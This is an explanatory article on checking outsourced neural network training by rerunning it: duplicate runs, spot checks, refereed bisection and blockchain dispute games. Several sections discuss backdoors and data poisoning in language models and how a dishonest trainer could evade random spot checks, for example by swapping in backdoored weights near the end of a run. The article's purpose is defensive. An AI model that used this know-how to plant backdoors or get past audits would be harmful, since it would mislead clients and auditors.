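# Verifying outsourced neural network training by re-execution: replication, refereed delegation and hardware nondeterminism

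## Handing training to someone else, and checking it by running it again

To verify neural network training by re-execution, a second party repeats all or part of the computation and compares the results. The need arises when one organisation trains a network for another. A neural network is a long calculation whose outcome depends on adjustable numbers called weights, which are set by training. A program feeds the network examples, measures the error in its outputs, and adjusts every weight slightly to reduce that error, repeating this many thousands of times. Training a network with billions of weights takes hardware that few organisations own, so some companies sell training as a service. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024) names Amazon SageMaker, Together AI, Replicate and OpenAI's fine-tuning service among the providers.

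The customer gets back a file of numbers, and nobody can tell from the file how the provider produced them. Srivastava and colleagues give the example of an education start-up that wants to fine-tune Llama-70b, an existing language model with 70 billion weights, by training it further on the start-up's own teaching material. The start-up has neither the machines nor the expertise, so it pays a provider that has both. If the model later behaves oddly, the start-up may suspect that the provider trained it incorrectly, but it has no evidence.

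Four roles recur in schemes for checking outsourced training. The *client* orders a training run that it cannot carry out itself. The *trainer*, whom the client does not trust, carries out the run. An *auditor* reruns all or part of the job to check it. A *referee*, who has little computing power, decides which of two disagreeing parties is wrong. One party can hold two roles. For example, *Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) lets either the client or a program on a blockchain act as referee. Srivastava and colleagues call the referee a judge and envisage someone who could settle a legal claim after redoing a small part of the training.

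A dishonest trainer might simply do less work than the client paid for. It could stop early, hand over a half-trained model and keep the money it saved. The client may find the model mediocre, but has no way of knowing what score the full run would have reached.

A trainer may also alter the data, which researchers call data poisoning. The start-up's trainer could add documents that spread misinformation or remove some of the teaching material. It would still do all the computing, so a check on the amount of computing would not catch the change.

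The trainer could also plant a *backdoor*, a behaviour that the trainer chooses and the model shows only when the input contains a trigger, such as an odd phrase. Srivastava and colleagues give the example of a model that pushes a political agenda in response to specific prompts. A test score is an average over inputs the client chose, and these are unlikely to include the trigger because only the trainer knows it. On all other inputs the model can behave like an honestly trained one, so it earns the same score.

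Re-execution avoids this difficulty by checking the training process instead of the trained model, but it doesn't protect against a backdoor that was already in the data the client asked to have used.

### Training as a chain of states

Training proceeds in steps. The *training state* after each step consists of the weights and any values kept by the optimizer, the rule that turns measured errors into changes of the weights. Adam, a common optimizer, stores two extra numbers for every weight. With Adam, a model of 8 billion weights, at four bytes per number, has 32 gigabytes of weights and a training state of about 96 gigabytes.

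Call the starting state C₀ and the state after the last step Cₙ. The run is then a chain

C₀ → C₁ → C₂ → … → Cₙ

and the same rule produces every link:

Cᵢ₊₁ = F(Cᵢ, Bᵢ, rᵢ)

Here Bᵢ is the batch of examples for that step, and rᵢ stands for any random numbers the step uses. F runs the batch through the network (the forward pass), computes how each weight contributed to the error (the backward pass), and updates the weights using the optimizer. The client's finished model is the set of weights in Cₙ.

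Suppose the client and trainer have fixed in advance everything that enters this calculation: the data and their order, the code, the settings such as the learning rate (known as hyperparameters), the initial weights and the random seeds. Together these form a complete *specification*. It includes the seeds because a computer generates random numbers from a formula, and the same seed always yields the same sequence. The specification leaves the trainer no choices, so there is exactly one correct Cₙ, and anyone with the specification and enough hardware can compute it. A trainer that skipped steps, swapped documents or edited weights will almost certainly produce a different result.

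A complete specification is important. If it leaves out the order of the data, for instance, very many final states are legitimate, and the trainer can try several and hand over the one it prefers.

The chain also allows cheating to be traced to a single step. If C₀ is right and Cₙ is wrong, some step must start from a correct Cᵢ and end in an incorrect Cᵢ₊₁, and redoing that step is enough to prove the cheating. An auditor who has a saved state can start from there without repeating the earlier steps, and several auditors can check different stretches at once. All this assumes that the same arithmetic gives the same bits on two machines, which is often untrue of ordinary GPUs (the graphics processors that do most training).

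### Hashes, commitments and Merkle trees

Comparing states directly is awkward when each one fills 96 gigabytes, so the parties usually compare cryptographic hashes instead. A cryptographic hash function turns data of any length into a short string of fixed length. SHA-256, the example Arun and colleagues use, gives 32 bytes. The same input always gives the same hash, and nobody knows a feasible way to find two different inputs that share one. So if two parties hold equal hashes, they can assume their states are equal. Hashing is quick, but the time adds up if the trainer does it after every step. On a computer with an Apple M3 chip, Arun and colleagues needed about 2.5 seconds to hash the full state of a Llama model with one billion weights and around 15 seconds for one with eight billion. Trainers therefore save or hash only some states, called *checkpoints*.

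A hash can't show that two sets of weights are nearly the same, because changing a single bit of one weight produces an unrelated hash.

A trainer that publishes the hash of a checkpoint has made a *commitment*. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, describe a commitment as locking a large piece of data into a short fingerprint, so that the trainer can reveal the data later but can no longer change them. The trainer has to publish the hash before an auditor asks about a particular step. Otherwise, it could wait for a question about step 3,000 and then prepare an innocent-looking state for that step. A commitment can also keep the data secret until the trainer reveals them. A plain hash does this only if nobody can guess the data, but hashing the data together with a secret random string protects even guessable data.

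With many checkpoints, the trainer can commit to all of them at once in a *Merkle tree*. Take a run of 4,000 steps with a checkpoint every 1,000, and call the hashes of the four checkpoints h₁ to h₄. The trainer hashes them in pairs, then hashes the two results together (H stands for the hash function):

```
               root = H(a, b)
              /              \
      a = H(h₁, h₂)      b = H(h₃, h₄)
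       /       \           /       \
     h₁        h₂        h₃        h₄
```

The trainer publishes only the root, which is 32 bytes. If the auditor later asks for the third checkpoint, the trainer sends the state along with h₄ and a. The auditor hashes the state to get h₃, combines it with h₄ to get b, combines a with b, and checks whether the result equals the published root. Two extra hashes are enough to show that this state is one of the four. For a million checkpoints, it would take 20 extra hashes, or 640 bytes.

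The tree can also show where two complete runs first differ, without anyone sending any weights. Suppose the trainer swapped some documents between steps 2,000 and 3,000, and an auditor has repeated the run honestly with checkpoints at the same steps. The two roots differ. The values for a match but those for b do not, so the first deviation is in the second half of the run. One level down, the h₃ values differ, which places the first deviation between steps 2,000 and 3,000. The h₄ values also differ because every later state inherits the change.

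The same technique can fix the specification in advance. *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, a June 2026 proposal by Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, would have the trainer publish one hash before training starts. The hash covers a description of the architecture and training procedure, the Merkle root of the dataset and the Merkle root of the initial weights. An auditor who replays a step can then ask for a short proof that the batch came from the agreed data, which a trainer that had secretly added its own documents could not supply.

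### The price of a cryptographic proof

Re-execution needs a second party with powerful hardware, and that party usually sees the data and the weights. A cryptographic proof of training would avoid both. The trainer hands over a short string with the model, and anyone can check the string without repeating the training. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) calls this verifiable computing. A false claim passes the check with only negligible probability, whoever makes it. If the proof is *zero-knowledge*, the checker also learns nothing about the data or the weights except that the claim is true.

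To produce such a proof, the trainer rewrites the training step as equations over a finite field, such as the whole numbers modulo a large prime. It commits to the intermediate values and then answers random challenges that it could not answer consistently if the equations failed. The sumcheck protocol is widely used for matrix products, where each entry is a long sum. It reduces a claim about a sum of 2ⁿ terms to n short rounds with one random challenge in each. The checker has little work to do, but the trainer has a great deal. AI chips are fast at 8-bit and 16-bit arithmetic, while many proof systems use numbers about 256 bits long. The intermediate values also take up a lot of memory. Xia and colleagues report that proving one fine-tuning step of a 7-billion-weight model allocates about 2.9 terabytes of GPU memory in total, and that the work fits on one 80-gigabyte card only because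 the trainer handles the layers one at a time.

In *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (2024), Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues report that their system, Kaizen, took 22 minutes to prove one training step of VGG-11, an image classifier, with 10 million weights and batches of 16. Checking the proof took 103 milliseconds, however long the training run. Later work often cites the proving time, but some papers give it as 15 minutes. *Engineering Trustworthy Machine-Learning Operations with Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2025) does so and also reports a 24-fold advantage over generic proofs, where the original reports 43-fold, so the two proving times probably come from different versions of the paper. Arun and colleagues mistakenly attach the 15 minutes to a network of 125 million weights. *zkDL* (2023) had already reported less than a second per step for an eight-layer network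 that also had 10 million weights. Networks of equal size can differ greatly in how much arithmetic they do, and Kaizen also combines each new proof into a single one for the whole run so far.

Researchers have since built provers for language models, mostly for an easier kind of training. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, freezes the existing weights and trains only small matrices added alongside them. Liao, Wang and colleagues (2025) used their system *zkLoRA*, later renamed VeriLoRA, to prove single LoRA steps on models of 3 to 13 billion weights in 122 to 249 seconds, with one training example per step. Computing the commitments took a further 156 to 554 seconds. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) reports 16.8 or 31.2 seconds per step, depending on the size of the added matrices, but Xia and colleagues list its model size as not reported, so it is hard to tell how much of an improvement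 this is.

Xia and colleagues, one of whom also worked on zkLoRA, ran that prover again in 2026 and timed it against the plain computation. On a 7-billion-weight model, proving one step took 38 seconds for an input of 64 tokens (word fragments) and 253 seconds for 2,048 tokens, which is 5,000 and 11,100 times as long as running the step. At that rate, a thousand of the longer steps would take about 23 seconds to run and nearly three days to prove on one GPU. More GPUs would shorten the wait but not reduce the total GPU time. Tan, Gascón and colleagues (2025) point out that with any method that proves the whole training process, the prover's work grows in proportion to the number of steps.

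Nobody has produced a proof of a full pre-training run, the long first phase in which a language model learns from raw text. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues cite an estimate that the overhead would be around 500,000-fold. They also note that existing provers check fixed-point arithmetic in place of the floating-point arithmetic that GPUs perform. Their own design would cut the trainer's overhead during the run to single-digit percentages by proving only sampled pieces, but it is still a blueprint, and it requires the trainer to be able to reproduce a challenged step bit for bit.

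Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *zkLLMPoT*, say that proving every backward pass of a large language model is impractical with current techniques. They instead prove only how well a committed checkpoint scores on text that the auditor picks after the commitment. This takes 131 seconds for a model with 13 billion weights, counting only the operations their prototype covers. A backdoored model could also score well and receive a valid proof.

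Cryptographic proofs are therefore an option in 2026 for short fine-tuning jobs where secrecy justifies several thousand times the computation. Running the job again takes about as much computation as the first run. Arun and colleagues put the total for their replay-based scheme at less than ten times the computation of the run. But a replay convinces only those who trust the party that did it or have a way to settle a dispute about it.

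A client who checks training by re-execution has to decide who re-runs it and how much of it to re-run. The client might pay for a complete duplicate, check a few steps at random, or wait until two parties disagree. The client also has to decide when two results count as equal, because honest trainers using different machines can get results that differ in the last digit.

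## Full duplicate runs, majority votes and random spot checks

The simplest way to check a training run is to have several trainers repeat it. The client gives the same complete specification to k trainers, each trains the model from start to finish, and the client compares the hashes of the final weights. Assuming for now that honest trainers all get the same bits, two runs are enough to detect a single cheater, because its hash will differ from the honest one. But the client can't tell which hash is wrong, so a client who wants a usable model needs a third run and accepts the hash that most trainers returned.

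### When the majority is right

Suppose each trainer cheats with probability p, independently of the others, and all cheaters hand in the same wrong model. This last assumption is the worst case for the client. With three trainers, the vote goes wrong if two or three of them cheat:

P₃ = 3p²(1 − p) + p³

With five trainers, it takes three or more:

P₅ = 10p³(1 − p)² + 5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵

| Chance that each trainer cheats | Wrong result, one trainer | Wrong result, three trainers | Wrong result, five trainers |
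|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 0.03% | 0.001% |
| 10% | 10% | 2.8% | 0.86% |
| 20% | 20% | 10.4% | 5.8% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 60% | 60% | 64.8% | 68.3% |

Extra trainers help only if each one is more likely than not to be honest.

Cheaters who work separately usually do worse than those who collude. If two trainers each plant a different backdoor, their hashes differ, so the client sees no majority and knows that something is wrong. Lazy trainers are more of a problem, because two that both stop halfway submit identical weights without coordinating. A trainer could also wait for someone else to publish a hash and copy it. To prevent copying, each trainer can first commit to its hash combined with its name and a secret string, and reveal the hash only after all the commitments are in.

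Independence is harder to arrange. If the three trainers all rent GPUs in one data centre, its operator can alter all three runs. If the operator cheats with probability 10%, the vote fails 10% of the time, compared with 2.8% for independent trainers, and using thirty trainers in the same data centre would not help. With a smaller shared risk, say a 2% chance that a common cause corrupts every run and a 10% chance that each trainer cheats independently otherwise, three trainers give a wrong result 4.7% of the time and five give one 2.8% of the time, but no number of trainers brings this below 2%. The common cause might be a compromised software library that everyone installs, or one company trading under several names.

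The client pays for k full runs. With three trainers, it can save money by ordering two runs first and a third only if they disagree. The result is the same as a vote among three, because a third vote can't overturn two that match. If each trainer cheats with probability 10%, the first two disagree at most 19% of the time, so the client still pays for up to 2.19 runs on average. *TAO* (Yao, Su and colleagues, 2026), which presents a system for checking neural network computations across different GPUs, describes the cost of replication as a severe limit for large models. Its system uses votes only after a dispute has been narrowed to a single operation. Refereed delegation, the subject of the next section, needs only one honest trainer instead of an honest majority.

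### Lessons from volunteer computing

Scientists have used duplicate runs on untrusted machines for more than two decades. SETI@home, launched in May 1999, sent pieces of radio telescope recordings to volunteers' home computers, which searched them for signals from extraterrestrial civilisations. Some answers were wrong. *SETI@home* (2025), a description of the project's methods, attributes these to overheated or overclocked hardware, bugs in particular versions of the program, and volunteers who faked results to earn credit on the public leader boards.

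In 2005 the project moved to BOINC, a general platform for volunteer computing that a team at Berkeley had been developing since 2002. About 50 projects have used BOINC, on millions of computers (Anderson, 2022, *A brief history of BOINC*). To check results, its server sends each job to two unrelated computers and accepts the output if they agree. If they don't, it sends the job to a third, and continues until enough results match or it reaches a limit on the number of copies (Anderson, 2019, *BOINC*).

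Anderson's earlier *BOINC* paper, from 2004, points out that a malicious volunteer could collect large numbers of jobs, hoping to get enough copies of one job to outvote everyone else. BOINC's server therefore gives each user at most one copy of any job. Einstein@Home, which looks for pulsars and gravitational waves, required three matching results in its first year and two after that, as *The Einstein@Home search for radio pulsars and PSR J2007+2722 discovery* (2013) reports. The matching results had to come from different volunteers' computers. However, one person could get around such rules by opening several accounts.

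Lazy agreement was also a known problem. Some jobs, such as testing whether a large number is prime, nearly always have the same answer, and a cheater can return it without doing any work. Anderson recommends adding output that depends on intermediate results. The hashes of a training run's checkpoints would serve this purpose.

The projects also found that computers could return different results even when they ran the calculation correctly. Processors and mathematical libraries differ in the last bits of their floating-point results, and these differences build up over a long calculation. SETI@home allowed for this by requiring two reported frequencies to agree within 0.1 hertz and two power readings within 1%. Such a margin works if small errors stay small. BOINC's *Dealing with numerical discrepancies*, an older page of the platform's documentation, calls a program "divergent" if tiny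 numerical differences grow into unpredictably large ones. For these programs, which include many physical simulations, it is hard to choose a margin that accepts every correct result and still rejects the wrong ones.

BOINC's remedy for divergent programs is *homogeneous redundancy*. The server sorts computers into classes that should produce identical bits, and sends all copies of a job to the same class. If the first copy goes to an Intel machine running Windows XP, for example, so do the others. The server can then require their results to match exactly. BOINC originally defined the classes by operating system and processor maker, and later added finer ones that also depend on the processor model. Taufer, Anderson and colleagues (2005) applied the technique to molecular simulations in *Homogeneous Redundancy*. In *Validation problems (update)*, valterc (2014), the administrator of a BOINC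 project, reported that correct results from Windows computers were failing to match correct results from other machines. The project used homogeneous redundancy to keep its bit-for-bit comparison.

The technique limits which machines can take over a failed job. In *@Markku* (2004), a discussion on a volunteers' message board, one participant recalled that some Linux machines had begun failing every job from a project called Predictor within seconds. The server had by then reserved those jobs for Linux, so machines running other operating systems could not take them over. This is one volunteer's recollection, but the problem is general because similar machines tend to fail in similar ways. To get matching bits from duplicate training runs, a client would choose trainers with the same GPU model and software, perhaps from the same cloud provider, but each of these choices makes the runs less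 independent.

Replication halved SETI@home's effective computing power. BOINC later reduced the loss with *adaptive replication*. The server counts how many results in a row from a given computer have passed the comparison, and the longer this streak, the less often it duplicates that computer's jobs. A mismatch resets the count, and the computer must build up a new record before the server duplicates fewer of its jobs again. For SETI@home, this cut the overhead to a few percent. Anderson maintains that the method keeps the error rate low even with malicious volunteers. It suits a project with millions of small jobs, where one wrong answer usually does little harm. It is less suitable for a client with a single large training run, because a trainer could build up a good record on small jobs and then cheat on the large one.

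### Replaying a random sample of steps

An auditor can also spot-check steps within a single run. The trainer commits to its training states as it goes, and the auditor afterwards replays steps chosen at random. For each step, the auditor starts from the recorded state Cᵢ, runs the step with the agreed data and random numbers, and compares the result with the recorded Cᵢ₊₁.

If the trainer tampered with m of n steps, one random replay misses them all with probability 1 − m/n. For s random replays, the chance of catching at least one tampered step is therefore about

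1 − (1 − m/n)ˢ

The formula is approximate because it is for an auditor who may pick the same step twice. An auditor who never repeats a step is slightly more likely to catch a bad one, and if only one step is bad, the probability is exactly s/n.

In *OPEN-1B*, Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) describe a language model they trained in 80,957 logged steps. An auditor who replays 1% of those steps reruns about 810.

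| Steps tampered with | Chance of detection when replaying 1% | Share of steps to replay for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 95% |
| 10 | 10% | 26% |
| 100 | 63% | 3% |
| 1,000 | over 99.99% | 0.3% |

Spot checks are therefore very good at catching a trainer that saves money by skipping work. If it faked a tenth of the steps, 50 replays would have a 99.5% chance of exposing it and would use well under a thousandth of the run's compute. Spot checks are poor at finding a single bad step. A penalty can partly make up for this, but if the chance of detection is 1%, the penalty must be more than 99 times what the trainer stands to gain.

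A spot check can catch a bad step only by replaying that step. Suppose the trainer adds poisoned documents at step 3,000 and follows the specification from then on. Every later state is corrupted, but an auditor who checks step 3,001 starts from the corrupted state the trainer recorded and applies the same correct rule the trainer did, so the results match. A complete duplicate run does not have this weakness, because it starts from the agreed initial weights and never uses the trainer's recorded states.

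The table's figures also apply only if the auditor can start from any step, which requires the trainer to save every state. Donaghy and colleagues saved one every 100 steps. To cover 1% of that run, an auditor who replays whole segments between checkpoints would replay eight of the 810 segments. A trainer that put 100 tampered steps into one segment would then face a 1% chance of detection instead of 63%.

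### How many steps a backdoor needs

How much this matters depends on how little tampering can plant a backdoor. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion weights. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the training text. Each contained ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then gibberish, to train the model to produce gibberish whenever the trigger appeared.

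The attack worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents but failed with 100. It took no more poisoned documents to attack the largest models than the smallest, even though the largest were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text. For a model with 13 billion weights, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text. The number of poisoned examples also mattered much more than their share of the data during fine-tuning, even when the researchers increased the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples.

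Donaghy and colleagues cite this finding as a reason why probabilistic checks could miss a backdoor. Whether random replay would miss it depends on how the trainer spreads the poisoned documents. If the trainer scatters them as Souly and colleagues did, nearly every document lands in a different step, so about 250 of the 80,957 steps are bad. An auditor who replays 1% of the steps then has a 92% chance of hitting at least one bad step.

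The trainer would prefer to put all the poisoned documents in one step, and they would fit. They averaged 1,680 tokens and totalled 420,000, while a typical step of the Open-1B run processed 4.7 million. But it's doubtful that this would work. In further tests on a model with 6.9 billion weights, Souly and colleagues found that the attack needed more poisoned examples overall when batches were dense with them. They suspect that a model needs a certain number of successive updates on poisoned text. Further training on clean data also gradually weakened the backdoor, at a rate that depended on how they had inserted it. They did not test whether their backdoors would survive realistic safety training.

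Unlike an outsider who can only slip documents into the data, the trainer also controls the weights. It could train a backdoored copy off the record for as many steps as needed, then substitute those weights in the last recorded step. No clean training would follow to weaken the backdoor, and only one step would fail to replay. The auditor could always check the last step, but the trainer could then make the switch somewhat earlier. Souly and colleagues saw the backdoor fade only slowly over 1,700 or more clean steps, so a switch a few hundred steps before the end could well survive. Random sampling is therefore a weak defence, and an auditor must check every step to rule out this attack.

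### Replay by regulators

Governments might also want to check training runs, to find out whether a developer has broken rules on large models. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, Shavit (2023) proposes a system in which AI chips would occasionally record a hash of the weights in their memory. The developer would keep a transcript of each run, with its settings, data order and checkpoints. An inspector who found a hash on a chip could demand the transcript that led to it, and so learn what the chip had been used for.

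Shavit uses the same arithmetic as the spot checks above to estimate how many chips to inspect, but replaces the share of tampered steps with the share of chips that took part in a forbidden run. That share is reduced slightly because some of those chips won't have stored a hash in time. By Shavit's figures, if a developer with 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips used 314 of them for a year on a forbidden run, inspecting about 770 chips a year would give a 90% chance of catching it.

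The inspector must then establish that the transcript is genuine. Shavit proposes that the inspector pick pairs of neighbouring checkpoints, replay the training between them, and accept a small numerical difference. This procedure comes from proof-of-learning, an earlier scheme for showing who trained a model. Shavit rejects repeating the whole run because it would take as much computation as the original, developers would refuse to hand over their data and weights, and hardware noise makes even identical runs diverge. To protect trade secrets, the partial replay would take place on a "trusted cluster", a group of chips that both sides trust and that has no connection to the outside world. The developer would hand over only hashes at first, then load the real data inside the cluster.

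A developer in this position has more opportunity to cheat than the trainer of a client's model, because no client has fixed the specification in advance. It can invent a transcript of a harmless run after training, and a government might use more computing power on the forgery than on the real run. Shavit suggests that developers commit to their data and settings before training begins, when they can't yet know which weights the chips will record. It isn't clear how to do this for reinforcement learning, where the model generates much of its training data during the run. A developer might also report one long run as several short ones, each starting where the last stopped. Requiring all initial weights to come from a known random generator with a short seed would prevent this.

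Shavit presents the scheme as a set of open problems and acknowledges that other researchers had already found ways to fool the original proof-of-learning checks.

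## Refereed delegation: finding the first disputed step

When two full runs disagree, the client must find out which trainer cheated. *Refereed delegation* does this without a third full run, if one of the two trainers is honest. A referee makes the trainers narrow their disagreement to a single training step and then replays that step.

The model comes from complexity theory, the study of how much computation different problems require. In a refereed game, two very powerful players argue for opposite answers in front of a weak referee, who must decide which is right. Feige and Kilian analysed such games in 1997. Canetti, Riva and Rothblum (2011), in *Practical delegation of computation using multiple servers*, applied the idea to cloud computing. Their client sends a program to several servers and is guaranteed to identify the right answer if at least one server is honest. They built Quin,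 a prototype for Windows programs, and tried it on real cloud servers.

The journal version, *Refereed delegation of computation* (2013), also gives a protocol with only one round of messages for computations that split into many parallel parts. Training is a long sequence of steps that each depend on the previous one, so repeated halving suits it better.

### Halving the disputed stretch

Two trainers, A and B, start from the initial state C₀, which the specification fixes. Each sends the referee a hash of its final state. If the hashes match, the client accepts the model. If they differ, the referee asks both trainers for the hash of the state halfway through the run. If those hashes match, the referee searches the second half of the run; otherwise, it searches the first half. Either way, the remaining stretch begins with a state on which the trainers agree and ends with one on which they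 don't. The referee keeps halving the stretch in this way until it is one step long, so that the trainers agree on Cᵢ but disagree on Cᵢ₊₁.

The referee then gets the full state Cᵢ from either trainer and checks it against the hash that both gave. It takes the batch and the random seed from the specification, replays the step, and rejects any trainer whose hash for Cᵢ₊₁ differs from the hash of the result.

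Suppose a training run has 80,957 steps, as many as Open-1B's, and B slipped poisoned documents into the step from C₃₀₀₁ to C₃₀₀₂ but otherwise followed the specification.

| Round | Hashes match at state | Hashes differ at state | Midpoint | Hashes at the midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 80,957 | 40,478 | differ |
| 2 | 0 | 40,478 | 20,239 | differ |
| 3 | 0 | 20,239 | 10,119 | differ |
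| 4 | 0 | 10,119 | 5,059 | differ |
| 5 | 0 | 5,059 | 2,529 | match |
| 6 | 2,529 | 5,059 | 3,794 | differ |
| … | … | … | … | … |
| 15 | 2,998 | 3,003 | 3,000 | match |
| 16 | 3,000 | 3,003 | 3,001 | match |
| 17 | 3,001 | 3,003 | 3,002 | differ |

After 17 rounds, the referee knows which step to replay. No dispute over this run can take more rounds, because each round halves the range to search and the run's 80,957 steps are fewer than 2¹⁷ (131,072). The trainers have sent 36 hashes in total (1,152 bytes), and a run twice as long would need only one more round. Random spot checks would probably have missed this one bad step, but the referee is certain to find it, only because another trainer did the whole run honestly.

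### Why an honest trainer cannot lose

The trainers' hashes match at C₀ and differ at Cₙ, so somewhere in the chain a match must be followed directly by a mismatch. Repeated halving always finds such a place, because the referee keeps the half that starts with a match and ends with a mismatch.

Suppose A is honest. Its hash for Cᵢ is then the hash of the correct state, and B gave the same hash. The referee replays the step from that state and gets the correct Cᵢ₊₁, which matches A's result, so A passes and B fails. B could pass only by finding a different state with the same hash as Cᵢ, which is infeasible.

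B might try to steer the referee's search away from the step where it cheated by keeping an honest copy of the run and giving correct hashes at some midpoints. The referee may then end up at a later step than the first one B tampered with. But B loses at that step too, because it still claims to have gone from a correct state to an incorrect one.

The argument assumes that the referee can carry out a whole training step and that its result will match an honest trainer's bit for bit. The first assumption is hard to meet with a large model, so Arun and colleagues narrow the dispute further, to one operation within the step.

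### More trainers, silence and shared lies

With more than two trainers, the referee settles disputes between two trainers at a time. If k trainers give k different answers, k − 1 disputes are enough to eliminate all but one. An honest trainer wins every dispute, so its answer survives. The disputes can also be arranged as a knockout tournament, with those in each round run in parallel, so eight trainers would need three rounds.

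With a referee, the client gets a wrong model only if every trainer cheats. If each trainer cheats independently with probability 10%, the client gets a wrong model at most 1% of the time with two trainers and 0.1% with three, compared with 2.8% for a majority vote among three. If that probability is 60%, three trainers and a referee fail 21.6% of the time, while the vote fails 64.8%. Neither a referee nor a vote protects against a common cause that corrupts every run.

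If all the trainers submit the same wrong model, the referee sees no dispute. If they submit different wrong models, the referee catches all but one, as Arun and colleagues point out, and accepts the remaining wrong model. Winning a dispute therefore proves that a model is correct only if at least one trainer was honest.

A trainer that sees it is about to lose may stop answering, so the referee has to set a deadline and count silence as defeat. An attacker who can't win the dispute may then try to block the honest trainer's messages until the deadline passes.

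### Blockchains as referees

A client who acts as its own referee can't easily convince outsiders that it judged fairly. A blockchain, which is a record that many computers maintain together, can serve as a public referee. Some blockchains, such as Ethereum, also include small programs called smart contracts, which all of these computers run. This repetition makes computation expensive, but a referee has to do very little of it. Allen and colleagues note that blockchains don't keep data confidential by default, which matters to a client with private training data.

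*A scalable verification solution for blockchains* (Teutsch and Reitwießner, 2017) proposed TrueBit, a market for computation with Ethereum as the judge. Teutsch and Reitwießner devised the halving game independently of Canetti, Riva and Rothblum. To save rounds, they let the accused party post several hashes at a time. With 100 hashes per round, a dispute over 80,957 steps would take three rounds instead of 17. Only the disputed part of the computation has to become public.

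Arbitrum uses the game to protect billions of dollars. It processes transactions outside Ethereum and posts claims about the results to Ethereum, which accepts a claim if nobody disputes it within about a week. This arrangement is called an optimistic rollup. *BoLD* (Alvarez, Arneson and colleagues, 2024) describes the dispute protocol that Arbitrum introduced in 2020. As in chess, each side had a clock that ran only during its own turn, and a side lost if its clock ran out. The moves took a few hours, but each clock allowed about a week in case an attacker temporarily kept the honest side's messages off Ethereum.

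In this protocol, a participant could back the correct final result and still lose a dispute on purpose by giving wrong intermediate hashes. An attacker with N identities could use one to back a false result and the rest to back the true one, then have the rest lose to the first one at a time, as slowly as possible. This would delay the outcome by roughly 2N clock periods. Arbitrum therefore allowed only a fixed group of a little over ten participants with well-known reputations.

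Its replacement, BoLD, requires each claim to include a Merkle root that commits to every intermediate state. Any question about a midpoint then has only one correct answer, which anyone who has done the computation can give. If one defender of the true result gives up or is dishonest, another can take over. Disputes end within two clock periods, however many false claims there are. Alvarez and colleagues estimate that, even if no messages were blocked, eight false claims could hold up a knockout tournament for four weeks, compared with one week for BoLD. Arbitrum switched its main network to BoLD on 12 February 2025, and anyone can now take part in disputes.

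The same problem arises in training if a referee groups trainers by their final hash and lets one represent the group, because a dishonest member could submit the correct model and then deliberately lose the dispute. The referee can avoid this by grouping trainers by the Merkle root of all their states, or by letting every trainer defend itself.

Hashing every state takes a lot of computation, so BoLD works at several levels of detail. In an example with 2⁵⁵ steps, the parties first hash only every 2²⁵th state, then hash the states in between only for the disputed stretch. Arbitrum's *Fraud Proof Protocols* considers a single-level version with 26 halvings, after which a party proves the remaining piece cryptographically. It estimates the fees for one such dispute at about 1.3 ether (Ethereum's currency).

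### When checking does not pay

A client could save money by copying the optimistic approach: ordering one run and letting auditors repeat it and dispute the result before a deadline. But an auditor who repeats an honest run spends a lot and finds nothing, and *Shades of Finality and Layer 2 Scaling* (2022) observes that it is cheaper to assume somebody else has checked. If every auditor does this, the trainer can cheat without being caught.

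Researchers call this the *verifier's dilemma*. The term first described the situation of blockchain miners, who are expected to check one another's transactions without pay. Teutsch and Reitwießner blame it for a split in the Bitcoin network in July 2015.

A simple model shows why it is hard to escape. Suppose a check costs c and an auditor who catches a cheat earns R. If the trainer cheats with probability q, checking pays only when qR > c. The trainer gains G from cheating undetected and loses a deposit D if caught. If the auditor checks with probability a, cheating pays only when (1 − a)G > aD. An auditor who always checked would put the trainer off cheating, and checking would then be a waste of money. But if the auditor stopped, cheating would pay again. In the only stable outcome, both sides act at random:

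q = c/R  and  a = G/(G + D)

Suppose a check costs $1 million, the auditor's reward for catching cheating is $20 million, the trainer would gain $10 million by cheating undetected, and the trainer's deposit is $90 million. The trainer then cheats 5% of the time and the auditor checks 10% of the time. Raising the deposit to $990 million reduces checking to 1% but leaves cheating at 5%. A larger deposit reduces cheating only if it also pays for a larger reward.

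Arbitrum reports a similar result from its researchers. Without a reward for checking, participants randomise in the only equilibrium. BoLD still has no built-in payment for checking. It relies on users who would lose money if a false claim went through.

### Planted errors, deposits and deadlines

TrueBit plants occasional errors so that auditors can be paid for finding them. Teutsch and Reitwießner considered paying auditors for every check, but an auditor could then approve everything without looking. Paying only for genuine errors would not work if there were hardly any. In TrueBit, the party doing a task commits to a right and a wrong answer, and only then learns from a random draw which one to present. About one task in 1,000 gets the wrong answer. An auditor who reports it wins a jackpot, and the client still receives the right answer afterwards.

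This addresses the dilemma because there are errors to find even when nobody cheats. If a fraction f of tasks contain planted errors and a check costs c, checking is profitable on average when the jackpot is larger than c/f. With errors planted in one task in 1,000, the jackpot must be more than 1,000 times the cost of a check. That is feasible for small tasks, but a training run that costs $1 million to repeat would need a jackpot of over $1 billion. Planting errors more often would shrink the jackpot but not the average payout, which must still cover the auditor's costs. Teutsch and Reitwießner expected to charge clients an extra 500% to 5,000% of the price of the task, far more than a second run would cost.

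Someone could also claim a jackpot several times under different names. To discourage this, TrueBit pays each of k claimants J/2ᵏ⁻¹, where J is the jackpot for a single claimant. Two claims together earn as much as one, and three earn less. But an attacker could find a planted error and claim it a hundred times, leaving almost nothing for anyone else. If this happened a few times, honest auditors might leave, and the attacker could then submit the false result it wanted accepted.

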